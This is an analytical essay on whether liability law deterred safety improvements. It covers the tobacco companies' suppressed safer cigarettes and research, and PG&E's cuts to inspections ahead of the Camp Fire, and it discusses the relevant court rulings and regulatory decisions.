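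Palladium, a metal used in catalytic converters, worked best, and nitrate salts improved the result. Compared with smoke from untreated tobacco, smoke from tobacco with added nitrate and about 400 parts per million of palladium caused up to 88% fewer non-cancerous tumors and up to 100% fewer cancerous ones. The nitrate produced extra nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, so Liggett also developed a filter to remove them. Almost no palladium reached the smoker.

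These details come from a confidential memo by Liggett's lawyers, who thought one could clearly predict "major health benefits" from the new cigarette. The minority staff of a congressional committee obtained the memo and published it with *Secret Attorney-Client Documents Are Evidence of Potential Crimes or Fraud* (Committee on Government Reform and Oversight, 1997). The lawyers were more optimistic than the evidence justified. Results on mouse skin may not hold for human lungs, and "up to 100%" describes only the best result. A test for tumors also cannot show whether a cigarette causes less heart disease or emphysema.

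Liggett spent $13 million on the biological tests through 1978, more than $30 million in 1997 dollars. SourceWatch's *Project XA* puts the project's cost at $15 million and reports that Liggett had begun stockpiling palladium for production. This was a serious investment in safety, but it is not clear that fear of lawsuits prompted it. The mouse experiment, public alarm and the first suits all came at about the same time, and a company that could show its cigarette was safer stood to win customers from its rivals. Some companies' early research also seemed to reflect real concern about health, according to a history of the industry that Givelber cites.

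The effect of liability on the decision to sell the cigarette is much better documented. In October 1977 Joseph Greer, Liggett's general counsel, drafted a memo on what would happen if the company advertised it. He thought that any advertisement implying a reduced health hazard might set off a wave of cancer suits and "in turn, result in infinite liability." In two recent cases, Liggett had told the court that painting smoke on mice was not a valid test. If it now advertised 80% fewer tumors in mice, Greer wrote, it would have "obliterated its defense." He also warned that the new product would show how much Liggett knew about cancer, which might make the company negligent if it didn't put a stronger warning on its existing brands. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, would demand proof of the health claims at a public hearing, and plaintiffs' lawyers could use whatever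 Liggett said there.

Liggett never sold the cigarette. One of its leading researchers later said the cigarette was ready for market in 1979, when the company dropped it on the advice of lawyers, though Givelber also gives 1978 as the year Liggett gave up. Mold, a Liggett scientist who had worked on the project, said the company feared lawsuits both for taking the cancer evidence seriously and for not having produced the cigarette earlier.

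Mold gave pressure from other tobacco companies as a second reason. According to SourceWatch, the U.S. government alleged that Brown & Williamson, a larger rival, had threatened Liggett's "very existence" if it sold the cigarette. Brown & Williamson's representative on a committee of industry lawyers allegedly said that the company would shut Liggett out of the industry's joint legal defense and its trade association, the Tobacco Institute. This allegation comes from the government's proposed findings of fact, which set out what one side wants the judge to find. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003) is an early version of these findings. Reynolds's lawyers, however, named Philip Morris as the company allegedly involved when they summarized Mold's story.

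The rivals did have a motive, because if Liggett sold a safer cigarette, smokers could use it as evidence against every other company. One firm's improvement would have raised all its competitors' legal costs, whereas the usual economic argument is that competition rewards the firm that makes its product safer. Liggett was also a small company that depended on a shared defense, which left it poorly placed to resist its rivals.

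Reynolds had worked on a palladium filter of its own but dropped it, partly because it calculated that commercial use would exhaust the world's palladium supply within a year. Mold said there would have been enough palladium. Reynolds's lawyers noted that car manufacturers' use of the metal seemed to support him, and worried about how a jury would react to the contradiction.

### How a safer product can increase liability

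Greer's advice made financial sense for a company that had already sold billions of dangerous cigarettes. Suppose a company's past sales will kill one million smokers and its sales over the next decade will kill another 200,000. If one death in a thousand leads to a successful claim costing $500,000, the company expects to pay $600 million. A new cigarette that halved the future deaths would reduce this to $550 million. But if juries took the new cigarette as proof that the old ones were needlessly dangerous, and one death in a hundred now led to a successful claim, the company would expect to pay $5.5 billion.

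In this example, the safer cigarette reduces the company's liability only if it raises the success rate of claims by less than about 9%. For a new company with no past customers, it would reduce liability unless the success rate more than doubled. The companies that have already done the most harm therefore have the strongest incentive not to improve the product.

American courts have long recognized a version of this problem. Under the rule on subsequent repairs, now Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a later safety measure to prove that the defendant was at fault. For example, a guest who falls down a dark staircase cannot prove that the owner was careless by pointing to a light installed the next day. Without the rule, owners might leave their stairs dark to avoid creating evidence against themselves.

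But the rule has many exceptions. One allows evidence of a later improvement to show that the improvement was feasible, if the defendant disputes this. Cigarette companies had always insisted that nobody could make a safer cigarette, so feasibility would be in dispute in any suit over a cigarette's design. Reynolds could have kept the evidence out only by conceding that a safer cigarette had been possible all along. Its lawyers concluded that the rule gave the company almost no protection.

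Mueller and Kirkpatrick, in a treatise on evidence that Givelber quotes, doubt that the rule matters much to large manufacturers. A company that leaves a known defect in place risks claims from all its future customers, and perhaps punitive damages, so it has good reason to make repairs whether or not past customers can use them as evidence. They add that this reason is strongest early in a product's life, when most of the customers are still to come. By the 1970s, cigarette companies had been selling essentially the same product for decades.

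Givelber doubts that a perfect rule would have changed the companies' behavior either. Since 1954 they had maintained that cigarettes did not cause disease and so did not need fixing.

### Lawyers and the laboratory

Research posed a similar problem. In March 1966 the American Tobacco Company's lawyers and scientists met to decide what its new laboratory should study. One of the lawyers, a Ms. Brown, advised them to study the chemistry and physics of smoke and leave its effects on health to outsiders. She said that if the company repeated the mouse experiments, a jury would take this as an admission that such experiments were meaningful. She also thought that any research the company could afford would look small compared with the scale of the diseases.

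Brown acknowledged that the law treated the company as knowing whatever scientists knew or could know about its products. The court in *Borel* later applied a similar standard to asbestos makers, but Brown read the law as allowing the company to meet the standard by relying on independent scientists, without producing any evidence of its own.

Givelber points out that the law did not require this caution. Research that found no link between smoking and cancer would have helped the companies in court, and even inconclusive research would have shown they were acting reasonably. Advice to do no research made sense only if management had already decided the results would probably be bad. In his view, the company had made that decision by the 1970s, and the lawyers supplied a justification for it.

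Reynolds ran animal experiments from 1965 to 1970 in a laboratory that employees called the "mouse house," then closed it and laid off the scientists. One of them said the company did not want to collect information that might be used against it. Company officials said an industry research council could do the work more efficiently. In 1985 a toxicologist attributed the closure to poor management and overspending, but he was working for Reynolds's lawyers, who wanted to know how litigants might interpret the laboratory's results.

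Liggett kept funding outside research, but its lawyers reviewed the proposals. In 1971 its general counsel, Fred Haas, supported a cancer study at Washington University because it had nothing to do with smoking, and he could not see how it could "ricochet to our detriment." Lawyers also edited what the company told doctors. In 1963 Liggett wanted to promote its Lark brand with evidence that the filter removed gases that stop the lungs from clearing themselves. Haas objected that doctors would rightly conclude that the company now believed animal experiments applied to people, which it had consistently denied in court.

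Wendy Wagner's 1997 law review article "Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products" offers a general explanation. Someone who sues over a toxic product has to prove that it caused the illness. For a disease that appears decades later, that takes expensive long-term studies, which neither victims nor the government is likely to conduct. A manufacturer that does no research can therefore usually avoid liability, while one that investigates may produce the evidence that ruins it. To reverse this incentive, Wagner proposes that if a company had not done basic safety tests, courts would presume that its product caused the harm unless the company proved otherwise. A company that had tested its product thoroughly and found it safe would be immune from suit.

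Wagner counts tobacco among the worst examples, but it only partly fits the theory. Academic scientists did study smoking, and according to Givelber, smokers usually had enough evidence of causation to reach a jury. They lost because jurors blamed them for smoking. Givelber accepts that the law rewards ignorance but doubts that Wagner's reform would have changed the outcome of many tobacco cases. Doing no research also let the companies say that they knew no more than their customers.

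A company that avoids research still has to worry that a competitor will do some. Helmut Wakeham, a senior researcher at Philip Morris, was asked in a deposition about a "gentleman's agreement" among the companies not to do biological research in their own laboratories. He confirmed having written that the industry's scientists could have made a vital contribution on smoking and health but had not been allowed to "because of the liability suit situation."

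Accounts differ on what the companies agreed to. Givelber describes an apparent agreement not to produce a safer cigarette. Cancer Research UK's *Big tobacco firms guilty of racketeering, rules US court* (2006) describes a promise not to harm each other's brands, and The Washington Times (2009), citing court records, reports that company heads agreed in 1953 not to advertise any brand as safer than the rest. The companies did not strictly keep to any ban on research or safer products. Reynolds ran animal research in its "mouse house", Liggett developed XA, a cigarette meant to be safer, and British American Tobacco continued basic research well beyond 1966.

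### Premier

In June 1980 a Reynolds lawyer, Samuel Witt, told the company's marketers that they must not acknowledge a health problem or offer to solve it, citing "product liability" as the reason. They were not to mention safer cigarettes, or even moderation, since recommending moderation implied that heavy smoking was harmful. He asked whether their files held any documents on developing a safer cigarette, and answered that of course they did not. Givelber reads this as a hint to get rid of any that existed.

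Reynolds was then starting to develop a safer cigarette. In 1981 Gerald Long, who later became its chief executive, proposed a product that would taste like a cigarette but that government bodies might declare "clinically safe." He hoped it would keep worried smokers and win back people who had quit. The company worked on it in secret, under code names such as Alpha.

The result was Premier, which heated tobacco instead of burning it. The smoker lit a carbon tip, and the heat produced a vapor of mostly water and glycerol, which picked up nicotine and flavor as it passed through the tobacco. Reynolds compared the process in a later version to hot water passing through coffee grounds. Many of the carcinogens in smoke form when tobacco burns, so heating it instead kept many of them from forming.

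Lawyers worked on Premier from early on. To show that the smoke was less harmful, Reynolds had to resume the kind of biological testing it had given up in 1970, which would raise the question of why. The lawyers studied whether plaintiffs' routine requests for documents would force the company to hand over the Alpha papers. They also prepared an answer to why Reynolds had not sold such a cigarette earlier. The company would say that the technology had not been available, and that the new product was meant to reassure people who worried about smoking, not to protect their health.

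The threat of lawsuits does not seem to be why Reynolds went ahead with a safer product. Long's reasons were commercial, and nothing in the papers Givelber discusses suggests that Reynolds expected Premier to reduce its liability. The company's lawyers treated Premier as a legal risk to contain.

They did so mainly by controlling what the company said. Before Premier's launch in 1988, J.F. Dorsey of Reynolds's law department told the sales staff not to call it safe, or safer than other cigarettes, however hard customers pressed them. They could say it gave a "cleaner smoke." Dorsey explained that any stronger claim might be twisted into an admission that other cigarettes were hazardous. One employee had asked why they should be "killing" themselves to make the product safe if they were not going to market it that way.

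The rule against health claims was also meant to keep regulators away. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no general authority over cigarettes, but it had treated a few brands as drugs because of claims in their advertising. The American Medical Association led a campaign for the FDA to treat Premier as a drug too, with support from the American Public Health Association and state health departments. These groups rejected the idea of a safer cigarette.

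Smokers disliked Premier's taste and found it hard to draw on. After three months, shipments were 95% below Reynolds's initial projections, and the company withdrew it at the end of February 1989. The ban on health claims probably hurt sales, because it kept Reynolds from giving smokers the best reason to put up with the taste. But the taste was bad enough that honest advertising might not have saved it. The failure helped Reynolds in court, because it supported the industry's argument that nobody could make a safer cigarette that people would smoke.

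### Did fear of lawsuits make cigarettes more dangerous?

Givelber thinks the threat of lawsuits probably did not lead tobacco companies to make safer cigarettes. The companies had strong reasons other than liability to deny that smoking was harmful, avoid research and keep quiet about safer products. Selling one brand as safer would have made customers wonder about the brands they already smoked, and some might have quit. Health claims would have invited regulation by the FDA or the FTC. Executives who knew too much also risked prosecution for lying to Congress. Givelber believes the companies would have behaved in much the same way even if sick smokers could not have sued.

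Givelber also doubts that there was much of a safer cigarette to suppress. Reynolds's scientists came to believe that only a product like Premier, which did not burn tobacco, could eliminate the biological activity of smoke. Low-tar cigarettes turned out to be no healthier, because smokers inhaled them more deeply to get the same nicotine. Many people would have welcomed a promise that low-tar brands were safe, but it would have been false, and the lawyers prevented the companies from making it. Givelber guesses that liability helped public health a little by discouraging reassurance that would have kept people smoking. Even a cigarette that really was less toxic could have done harm overall if it had attracted new smokers or kept others from quitting.

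Givelber uses Britain as evidence of what companies do when lawsuits are unlikely, because the loser of a case there pays the winner's costs. British companies also denied that smoking caused disease, but American companies pressed them to keep denying it, which weakens the comparison. In May 1980 an internal paper at British American Tobacco proposed admitting that smoking was probably harmful to some heavy smokers, and blamed "the severe constraint of the American legal position" for the company's lack of credibility. Reynolds's chief scientist soon met British American Tobacco's research director to argue against any change, and British American Tobacco kept to its denial. Givelber acknowledges that British American Tobacco's willingness to consider an admission may have reflected its lower risk of being sued.

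Givelber's argument about technical limits is also hard to apply to XA, Liggett's palladium cigarette. Nobody knows whether XA would have caused less disease, because Liggett dropped it before smokers could try it. Fear of liability may have kept XA off the market, and the same fear discouraged the research that could have settled whether a safer cigarette was possible. Givelber concedes that if a safer cigarette that smokers liked had existed, liability might well have been a reason not to develop it.

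Fires started by cigarettes are a harder case for Givelber, because a self-extinguishing cigarette does not have to be harmless to inhale. A 1983 British American Tobacco document records that the Tobacco Institute had decided not to work on self-extinguishing cigarettes "for product liability reasons." Expense was another motive. In 1988 Reynolds was able to estimate the cost of making its brands fire-safe, at $200 million to $300 million. Givelber reports this episode in a footnote and does not discuss how it affects his conclusion.

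The congressional committee's staff were more confident than Givelber that liability had suppressed a safer product. They concluded that Liggett had knowingly blocked a safer cigarette on its lawyers' advice. Greer's memo is strong evidence, because he wrote it at the time, for his own colleagues. But it is a draft, and the staff inferred from the outcome that the company had followed its advice. They had only a small selection of one company's papers, and they were arguing for the release of the rest.

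A federal court examined the question with far more evidence. In 1999 the Justice Department sued the major companies for fraud under racketeering law, claiming, among other things, that they had suppressed less hazardous cigarettes. The companies asked Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to reject this claim without a trial, but she refused in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2004). The government's proposed findings ran to more than 2,400 pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. After a nine-month trial, Kessler's ruling in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) found fraud "in most, but not all, of the areas alleged."

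Suppression of safer cigarettes was one of the exceptions. Kessler held that the evidence did not prove the companies had deliberately decided to keep safer cigarettes off the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She also found Liggett not liable. Greer's advice may still have had an effect, since one company could have dropped one product for fear of lawsuits even though a deliberate choice by the industry was not proven. But the alleged threat against Liggett should not be treated as a court finding.

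*DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) reproduces Kessler's finding that over about fifty years the companies had suppressed, concealed and terminated scientific research and destroyed documents, both to protect themselves in litigation and to avoid regulation. She called the role of the industry's lawyers "absolutely central." The loss of documents continued during the case, and in 2004 she imposed $2.75 million in sanctions on Philip Morris because eleven of its executives and officers had violated an order to preserve evidence.

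The evidence for misdeterrence is strong for research and disclosure but much weaker for the cigarettes themselves. Even for research, Kessler named both regulation and litigation as motives, which agrees with Givelber's view that the companies had several reasons to do the same thing.

Events after the companies stopped denying the harm also support him. By 2005 Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson publicly accepted that smoking causes disease, so a safer product no longer contradicted their official position. Reynolds had by then introduced Eclipse, a successor to Premier, and claimed that it reduced health risks. Opponents successfully challenged those claims in court, according to the review *Heated tobacco products for smoking cessation and reducing smoking prevalence*. Independent studies found that Eclipse users took in less of one important carcinogen but more carbon monoxide (*IQOS*).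 Philip Morris International began selling its own heated product, IQOS, in Switzerland and Japan in 2014. In 2020 the FDA allowed it to advertise that switching completely to IQOS reduces exposure to harmful chemicals, but not that it reduces the risk of disease (*Discussion of Heated Tobacco Products on Twitter*).

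## Did strict liability make Pacific Gas and Electric spend more on fire prevention before the Camp Fire?

PG&E spent more on its power lines in the decade before the Camp Fire, but liability does not seem to have directed the money to the places where a fire was most likely to start. When a California utility's power line burned down a house, the owner did not have to prove that the utility had done anything wrong. This gave PG&E a much weaker defense than asbestos and cigarette makers, who spent decades keeping sick people from winning in court. Even so, in 1995 and again in 2005, PG&E cut back inspections of the line that later started the Camp Fire, and an iron hook hung there for about 97 years until it wore through.

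### Liability without fault

California's constitution requires the government to pay when it takes or damages private property for public use. Usually the government condemns land and pays the owner first. If it damages property without doing so, the owner can sue, a reversal called inverse condemnation. The owner has to show that a public project caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless or could have foreseen it.

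Two cases against Southern California Edison, another of the state's three big utilities, established that the doctrine applies to companies owned by shareholders. In October 1993, strong winds in San Bernardino County snapped an Edison line, which touched a higher-voltage line. The surge destroyed equipment on a pole three-quarters of a mile away, and hot fragments set fire to the brush below. A jury found Edison negligent and awarded Virgil and Alice Barham $400,500, but the trial court rejected their inverse condemnation claim. They appealed because winning that claim too would entitle them to interest and other payments.

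In *Barham v. Southern Cal. Edison Co* (1999), the California Court of Appeal sided with the homeowners. The court reasoned that supplying electricity is a public use, that the law lets utilities condemn land for their lines, and that publicly owned utilities had already paid for nearly identical fires. It saw no rational basis for treating homeowners differently because shareholders owned the utility.

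The jury in *Barham* had found Edison negligent, which left some doubt about whether a careful utility would also be liable. The California Court of Appeal removed that doubt in *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. Southern California Edison Co.* (2012). Edison had fitted guards to keep animals off its equipment, but in January 2006 a large bird got past them and touched a live wire and grounded equipment at the same time. The current burned several of Pacific Bell's underground telephone cables. Pacific Bell dropped its negligence claim before trial and still won $74,767 for the cables, or $123,842 with interest and legal costs.

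Edison asked the judges to hold it liable only if it had acted unreasonably, which is the rule for flood-control projects, but they refused. A levee protects people from floods that would threaten them anyway, and strict liability might discourage anyone from building one, but the danger to Pacific Bell's cables came from Edison's own equipment. Edison has kept contesting the doctrine without success, most recently in lawsuits over the 2017 Thomas Fire, according to Abbott & Kindermann's *California Court of Appeal affirmed the principle that privately owned utilities can* (2024).

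Inverse condemnation covers only damage to property, which can include lost rent and business income. People injured in a fire, and the families of those killed, still have to prove fault. PG&E had faced inverse condemnation claims before the Camp Fire. Advocate Magazine's *Inverse condemnation and damage to private property*, by a lawyer for property owners, describes using the doctrine against the company over the 2010 San Bruno gas pipeline explosion and the 2015 Butte Fire.

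Both appeal courts justified the country's strictest liability rule as a way to share losses among everyone who benefits from a public service, so that they do not fall on a few unlucky owners. Neither justified it as a way to make utilities careful. Edison objected in *Pacific Bell* that it could not levy taxes and needed permission to raise its rates. The judges answered that Edison had offered no evidence that its regulator would refuse, so they were assuming that customers would pay. If they were right, the rule would have given shareholders little reason to prevent fires.

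### Who expected to pay for a fire

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, tested that assumption five years later. San Diego Gas and Electric (SDG&E), the smallest of the three, had spent $2.4 billion on claims and legal fees over fires that its lines started in 2007. Insurance and settlements covered most of it. In September 2015 the company asked to collect the remaining $379 million from its customers. CapRadio's *Who pays for wildfire damage?* (2017) put the charge at $1.67 a month for six years. Fox Business' *San Diego utility can't pass 2007 fire costs onto customers* reported that PG&E and Edison supported the request.

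On November 30, 2017, the California Public Utilities Commission unanimously denied SDG&E's request to recover its wildfire costs from customers. State law allows a utility to recover such costs only if it has managed its system prudently, and the commission found that SDG&E had not reasonably operated the equipment that started the fires (*CPUC Denies SDG&E's Request to Recover Wildfire Expenses*, 2017). The Camp Fire began less than a year later, so for nearly all the time PG&E was making decisions about the line that caused it, the company could hope that customers would pay whatever insurance did not.

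Even after the refusal, SDG&E's shareholders bore only about 16 cents of each dollar that the 2007 fires cost the company. That share understates the risk to PG&E's shareholders, because insurance pays only up to a fixed amount and shareholders are exposed to all losses above it. By 2019, PG&E estimated that its liability for the Camp Fire and the 2017 fires could exceed $30 billion (CBS News).

A utility was strictly liable to fire victims for property damage, so it had to pay them even if it had been careful. It could then recover the money from its customers if the commission found that it had been prudent. Shareholders therefore faced something close to a negligence rule, except that the utility had to prove its own care. In theory, such a rule still gives a company good reason to take reasonable precautions, as long as someone can tell whether it took them. The commission was badly placed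 to judge this because it employed no specialists in wildfire prevention between 2008 and 2018.

### Why replacing equipment paid better than inspecting it

Regulators set a utility's rates in advance, based on what it expects to spend. When PG&E built or replaced something, it could charge customers the cost plus a profit. For operating costs, such as inspecting towers and trimming trees, it could charge the forecast amount but no profit. If it spent less than the forecast, it kept the difference.

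This gave PG&E a reason to prefer replacing equipment to maintaining it. The Butte County district attorney gave an example in a 2020 report on the Camp Fire, which The Utility Reform Network (2020), a consumer group, attached to a filing with the commission. In the example, PG&E can repair a part for $1,000 or replace it for $10,000. The repair comes out of its maintenance budget and reduces its profit by $1,000, while the replacement lets it charge customers $10,500. But PG&E has to find worn parts before it can replace them, and finding them is part of maintenance.

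The report is the most detailed public account of how PG&E managed the line, but it presents the prosecution's case, which no defense lawyer challenged at trial because PG&E pleaded guilty.

PG&E's capital spending on electric transmission, the high-voltage part of its network, rose from $406 million in 2007 to $1.12 billion in 2016, with small dips in 2013 and 2016. The prosecutors did not dispute the increase, but objected that the money had not gone to the oldest and most worn equipment. PG&E also reported spending $190 million in 2016 and $208 million in 2017 on tree work related to drought and dying trees, on top of its routine trimming. California was then under a state of emergency over tree deaths, so this spending is weak evidence that liability led PG&E to do more prevention.

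It would be more useful to compare what PG&E spent on tree clearance and line maintenance each year with what regulators authorized. The district attorney's investigators did not make this comparison. They lacked the resources to analyze PG&E's finances fully and took its totals as correct. They did document pressure on the maintenance budget. PG&E's finance department gave inspectors a fixed time per tower, whether the tower stood beside a road or at the end of a steep trail. It allotted 89.5 hours to the 2014 ground inspection of the line that later started the Camp Fire. The crew took 121 hours, and a secretary charged some of those hours to other projects. Supervisors' bonuses depended partly on keeping within the inspection budget.

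### How PG&E responded to the growing danger

PG&E knew that its equipment could start serious fires. In October 2006 its risk managers reported that equipment failures had caused 20 fires the year before. They listed aging equipment as a weakness and called the company's strategy for equipment where towns meet wild land "limited." They proposed inspecting lines just before each fire season and replacing a type of bolted connector. A 2009 review for senior executives listed poor inspections and failure to replace old equipment among the causes of fires. PG&E did not replace the bolted connectors on the Camp Fire line until 2016.

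Meanwhile, PG&E resisted most of the commission's attempts to regulate fire safety. After the 2007 fires in southern California, the commission began hearings on new rules, many of which PG&E and Edison opposed. A proposal that utilities report every fire their equipment started, rather than only those larger than 100 acres, became a requirement in 2014, after six years. The two companies also resisted rules on mapping fire risk, and the commission did not adopt its statewide map until January 2018. One commissioner who served from 2011 to 2014 rated PG&E's obstructiveness nine out of ten.

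In 2012 the commission ordered Edison and SDG&E to write fire prevention plans. It told PG&E only to make a good-faith effort to decide whether it needed one. PG&E decided it did not and submitted a six-page summary of its fire precautions. According to an internal presentation the following year, PG&E had responded to 36% more fires than in 2012, and the area burned had almost doubled.

The cost of complying is enough to explain this resistance, but fear of liability could also have contributed. A map showing a line in a dangerous area, or a list of small fires along it, would help a regulator or a plaintiff argue that the utility should have done more. If the utility resisted for that reason, it would be the same misdeterrence that kept cigarette companies from studying smoke. However, the prosecutors' account includes nothing like the memos in which tobacco lawyers advised against such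 research.

In September 2015 a pine tree fell onto a PG&E line in Amador County and started the Butte Fire, which killed two people and destroyed hundreds of buildings. Investigators found that PG&E had cut its tree-trimming budget, used unqualified contractors as inspectors, and told them to ignore all but the most dangerous trees. The company had no program to check their work.

The costly Butte Fire gave PG&E a reason to look for similar problems elsewhere. The company continued its large-scale drought-related tree work, but it also remained under pressure to save on transmission maintenance. An internal email in October 2015, a month after the fire started, said the company would probably be unable to do any repairs from its tower inspections that year. Another, from August 2016, mentioned pressure to reduce transmission expenses in 2017. Different departments handled trees and towers,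 which may be why PG&E did not apply what it learned about trees to its towers.

In September 2018, PG&E announced that it would begin shutting off power lines during dangerous winds. Of its precautions, this is the most likely to have been a response to greater liability. The commission had refused SDG&E's request ten months earlier, and PG&E faced large claims over the October 2017 fires. But the commission had also authorized such shutoffs in July 2018, so the timing does not show which of these mattered most.

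The shutoff policy was too narrow to prevent the Camp Fire because it exempted all transmission lines of 115,000 volts and above, including the 115,000-volt line that failed. The public version did not mention this exemption. PG&E had considered covering some or all of the 115,000-volt lines, and gave investigators no documents explaining why it left them out. On November 6, 2018, PG&E warned about 70,000 customers in nine counties that it might cut their power two days later, then decided not to. Even if it had, the line that failed would have stayed on. The prosecutors found no evidence that the exemption was reckless.

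### The Caribou-Palermo line

The Great Western Power Company built the oldest part of the Caribou-Palermo line, in the Feather River Canyon, between 1919 and 1921. PG&E bought it in 1930 and never inventoried its parts. On some towers, a string of insulators and the live wire below them hung from a heavy iron hook that passed through a hole in a steel arm. As the wind moved the insulators, the hook and the edge of the hole wore each other away.

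PG&E checked the line less and less often as it aged.

| Policy adopted | Routine checks from the ground and air | Routine climbing inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | One ground patrol and two air patrols every year | 5% of towers every year |
| 1995 | One ground and one air inspection every two years | None |
| 2005 | One ground inspection every five years, with an air patrol in the other years | None |

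*Barham*, the 1999 ruling that made it easier for fire victims to collect from private utilities, falls between the last two rows of the table. Six years after it, PG&E reduced inspections of one of its oldest lines. The second ruling, in 2012, had no visible effect either. The next year PG&E formed a committee to look for savings in patrols and inspections, and to ask, among other things, whether the company was doing more than the industry standard. PG&E did not make inspections less frequent again, but the prosecutors concluded that it saved money by making each one less thorough.

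This is about the closest PG&E's history comes to testing how a change in liability alone affects safety spending, and the result is discouraging. The test is imperfect, partly because PG&E was already liable for fires it started through negligence, so the strict liability rulings added less to its exposure than they might seem to. It is also impossible to know whether PG&E would have cut inspections further without the rulings.

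PG&E had several warnings about the hooks. In 1987 its laboratory examined worn hooks from a Bay Area tower on what had originally been the same line, and supervisors told inspectors to look for the problem. By the 2000s that knowledge had largely disappeared. Everyone who had inspected the Caribou-Palermo line since 2005 told investigators that they had received no formal inspection training, and most did not know what an unworn hook looked like. Crews elsewhere noticed similar wear in 2011 and again in March 2018. After the second discovery, the laboratory estimated in a report that the steel plates that hold such hooks would last 97 to 100 years. PG&E did not circulate the report or order a search for old hooks.

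In 2010 an outside consultant, Quanta Technology, told PG&E that 44% of its 115,000-volt towers and poles dated from before 1931, and recommended testing a sample of those over 80 years old. Quanta cited a survey of 104 utilities, 63% of which made routine climbing inspections, on average every 4.2 years. PG&E did not follow the advice. A senior director later testified that Quanta's data on failures were too poor to justify large investments. That criticism may be fair, but PG&E kept citing Quanta's figures on the age of the equipment.

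The line failed repeatedly. In 2007 an employee asked for money to replace a section that he called dilapidated, and warned that its failure was "imminent." PG&E approved the project but canceled it in 2009, after spending nearly $800,000. The employee later told investigators that he had exaggerated to get the money. A broken connector started a five-acre fire in 2008, and PG&E did not inspect similar connectors on the other towers. In December 2012 five towers collapsed. PG&E put up wooden poles meant to last a few months, but they stayed until 2016.

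PG&E's method for ranking projects shows how it could overlook the risk of a catastrophic fire. In 2014 it scored each proposal from 1 to 10,000 for safety, for reliability and for the environment. Replacing the temporary poles scored 1 for safety, 1 for the environment and 178 for reliability. The line was remote and had only one dedicated customer, a power plant, so few people would notice an outage. One member of the scoring team reasoned that the poles would probably fall only in heavy rain, when "no wildfires are possible." California was then in a severe drought, and the canyon was known for high winds.

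A project to replace insulators on another part of the line scored 581. According to the district attorney's report, that project was meant to let PG&E charge customers for the money it had already spent on the canceled replacement. Whatever PG&E's lawyers and directors thought about liability, the engineers chose which towers to replace using a formula with three criteria, none of which measured what a fire would cost the company in court.

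### The Camp Fire and the guilty plea

By November 2018, wind had worn about seven-eighths of an inch into a hook that was originally fifteen-sixteenths of an inch thick. The hook broke early on November 8, and the live wire it held touched the steel tower and showered molten metal onto dry brush. State investigators found that the fire burned 153,336 acres and destroyed 18,804 buildings (UPI, 2019).

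Within six days of the fire, PG&E began climbing the towers on the Caribou-Palermo line and similar lines. A larger inspection program then found thousands of problems that the company had not known about. Exponent, an engineering firm, compared Caribou-Palermo with other lines in similar country and found that it needed the most urgent repairs. Before the fire, though, inspectors had not reported serious wear of this kind on any of the lines, because PG&E had generally failed to look for it.

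In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. The fire charge requires recklessness, meaning the company knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it. Prosecutors accused PG&E of "callous disregard" for the lives and property of residents. The company maintained that it valued public safety above everything else (KPBS).

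Prosecutors did not charge any individuals. Under California law, executives are guilty only if they took part in the crime or knew about the conduct behind it. Committees had made many of the decisions, some of them in the 1980s and 1990s. The departments responsible for towers and for wires each seem to have assumed that the other was looking after the hooks. As with asbestos, most of the people who saved the money were never at risk of paying for the harm, although here the harm occurred within hours.

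### Why liability had so little effect

PG&E had reason to hope that insurers and customers would pay for most fires, and it supported SDG&E's attempt to establish that they should. But this probably isn't enough to explain why PG&E neglected its towers, because inspections are cheap compared with fires. Suppose PG&E had climbed each of its more than 50,000 steel transmission structures every five years, at $1,000 a climb. That would have cost about $10 million a year. If shareholders bore the whole cost of a $10 billion fire, the inspections would pay for themselves by preventing one such fire every 1,000 years. If shareholders bore only 16%, as they did in San Diego, the inspections would have to prevent one every 160 years. PG&E told a federal court that failures of transmission equipment had started 18 fires between 2014 and 2017. A company that took its own risk reports seriously could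 well have found the inspections worthwhile even if it expected to pass on most of the liability.

Perhaps PG&E underestimated how fast the risk was growing. Three of California's five worst droughts have occurred since 2001. PG&E's president said that about 15% of its territory was at high risk of fire in 2012, and that the share had more than tripled by 2019. A line that had started only small fires for decades could now start one that destroyed a town. PG&E's record-keeping mistakes also suggest confusion more than a deliberate choice to accept the risk. In 2014, its list of towers in fire-prone areas omitted the one that later failed and included six that had already come down.

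Misjudgment explains the scoring of individual projects better than it explains the company's overall policy. Senior managers had ranked wildfire among the company's main risks since 2006, and by 2013 they knew the danger was growing. The hook would have worn through in any climate. The canyon had winds like those of November 8 about 20 times a year, and PG&E's instruments had recorded gusts of 70 miles an hour nearby in the 1980s.

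William Alsup, the federal judge who supervised PG&E's probation after the San Bruno explosion, wrote in April 2020 that the company "cheated on maintenance of its grid" for years to enlarge dividends, bonuses and political contributions. The shrinking time for inspections, the bonuses for staying within budget and the attempts to reclassify repairs as capital projects support his claim. The growth in capital spending is consistent with it, since PG&E earned a profit on that spending.

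Earnings pressure seems to best explain the lack of inspections, but the other two explanations help show why nothing counteracted it. Spending less on maintenance raised profits in the same year. The possible liability was distant, other people might pay most of it, and the staff who ranked projects did not count it. Once inspectors stopped finding worn parts, the planners who relied on their reports had no evidence that anything was wrong.

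### PG&E's case against the doctrine

PG&E, Southern California Edison and SDG&E all argued that it was unfair to make them pay for fires they had not negligently caused (InsuranceNewsNet's *Wildfires*). In their *Application for Rehearing of Decision 17-11-033 and Request for Expedited Action*, PG&E and Edison pointed out that courts had imposed this liability to spread losses across the community, which could not happen if the commission would not let utilities collect the money from customers. In its appeal, SDG&E called being held liable without being able to collect from customers a "whipsaw" (Los Angeles Times, 2018). A PG&E spokeswoman warned that investors might avoid California utilities just when the state wanted them to build cleaner energy systems (Insurance Journal's *Fallout for PG&E from California Wildfire Could Have Been Limited by Vote*, 2017).

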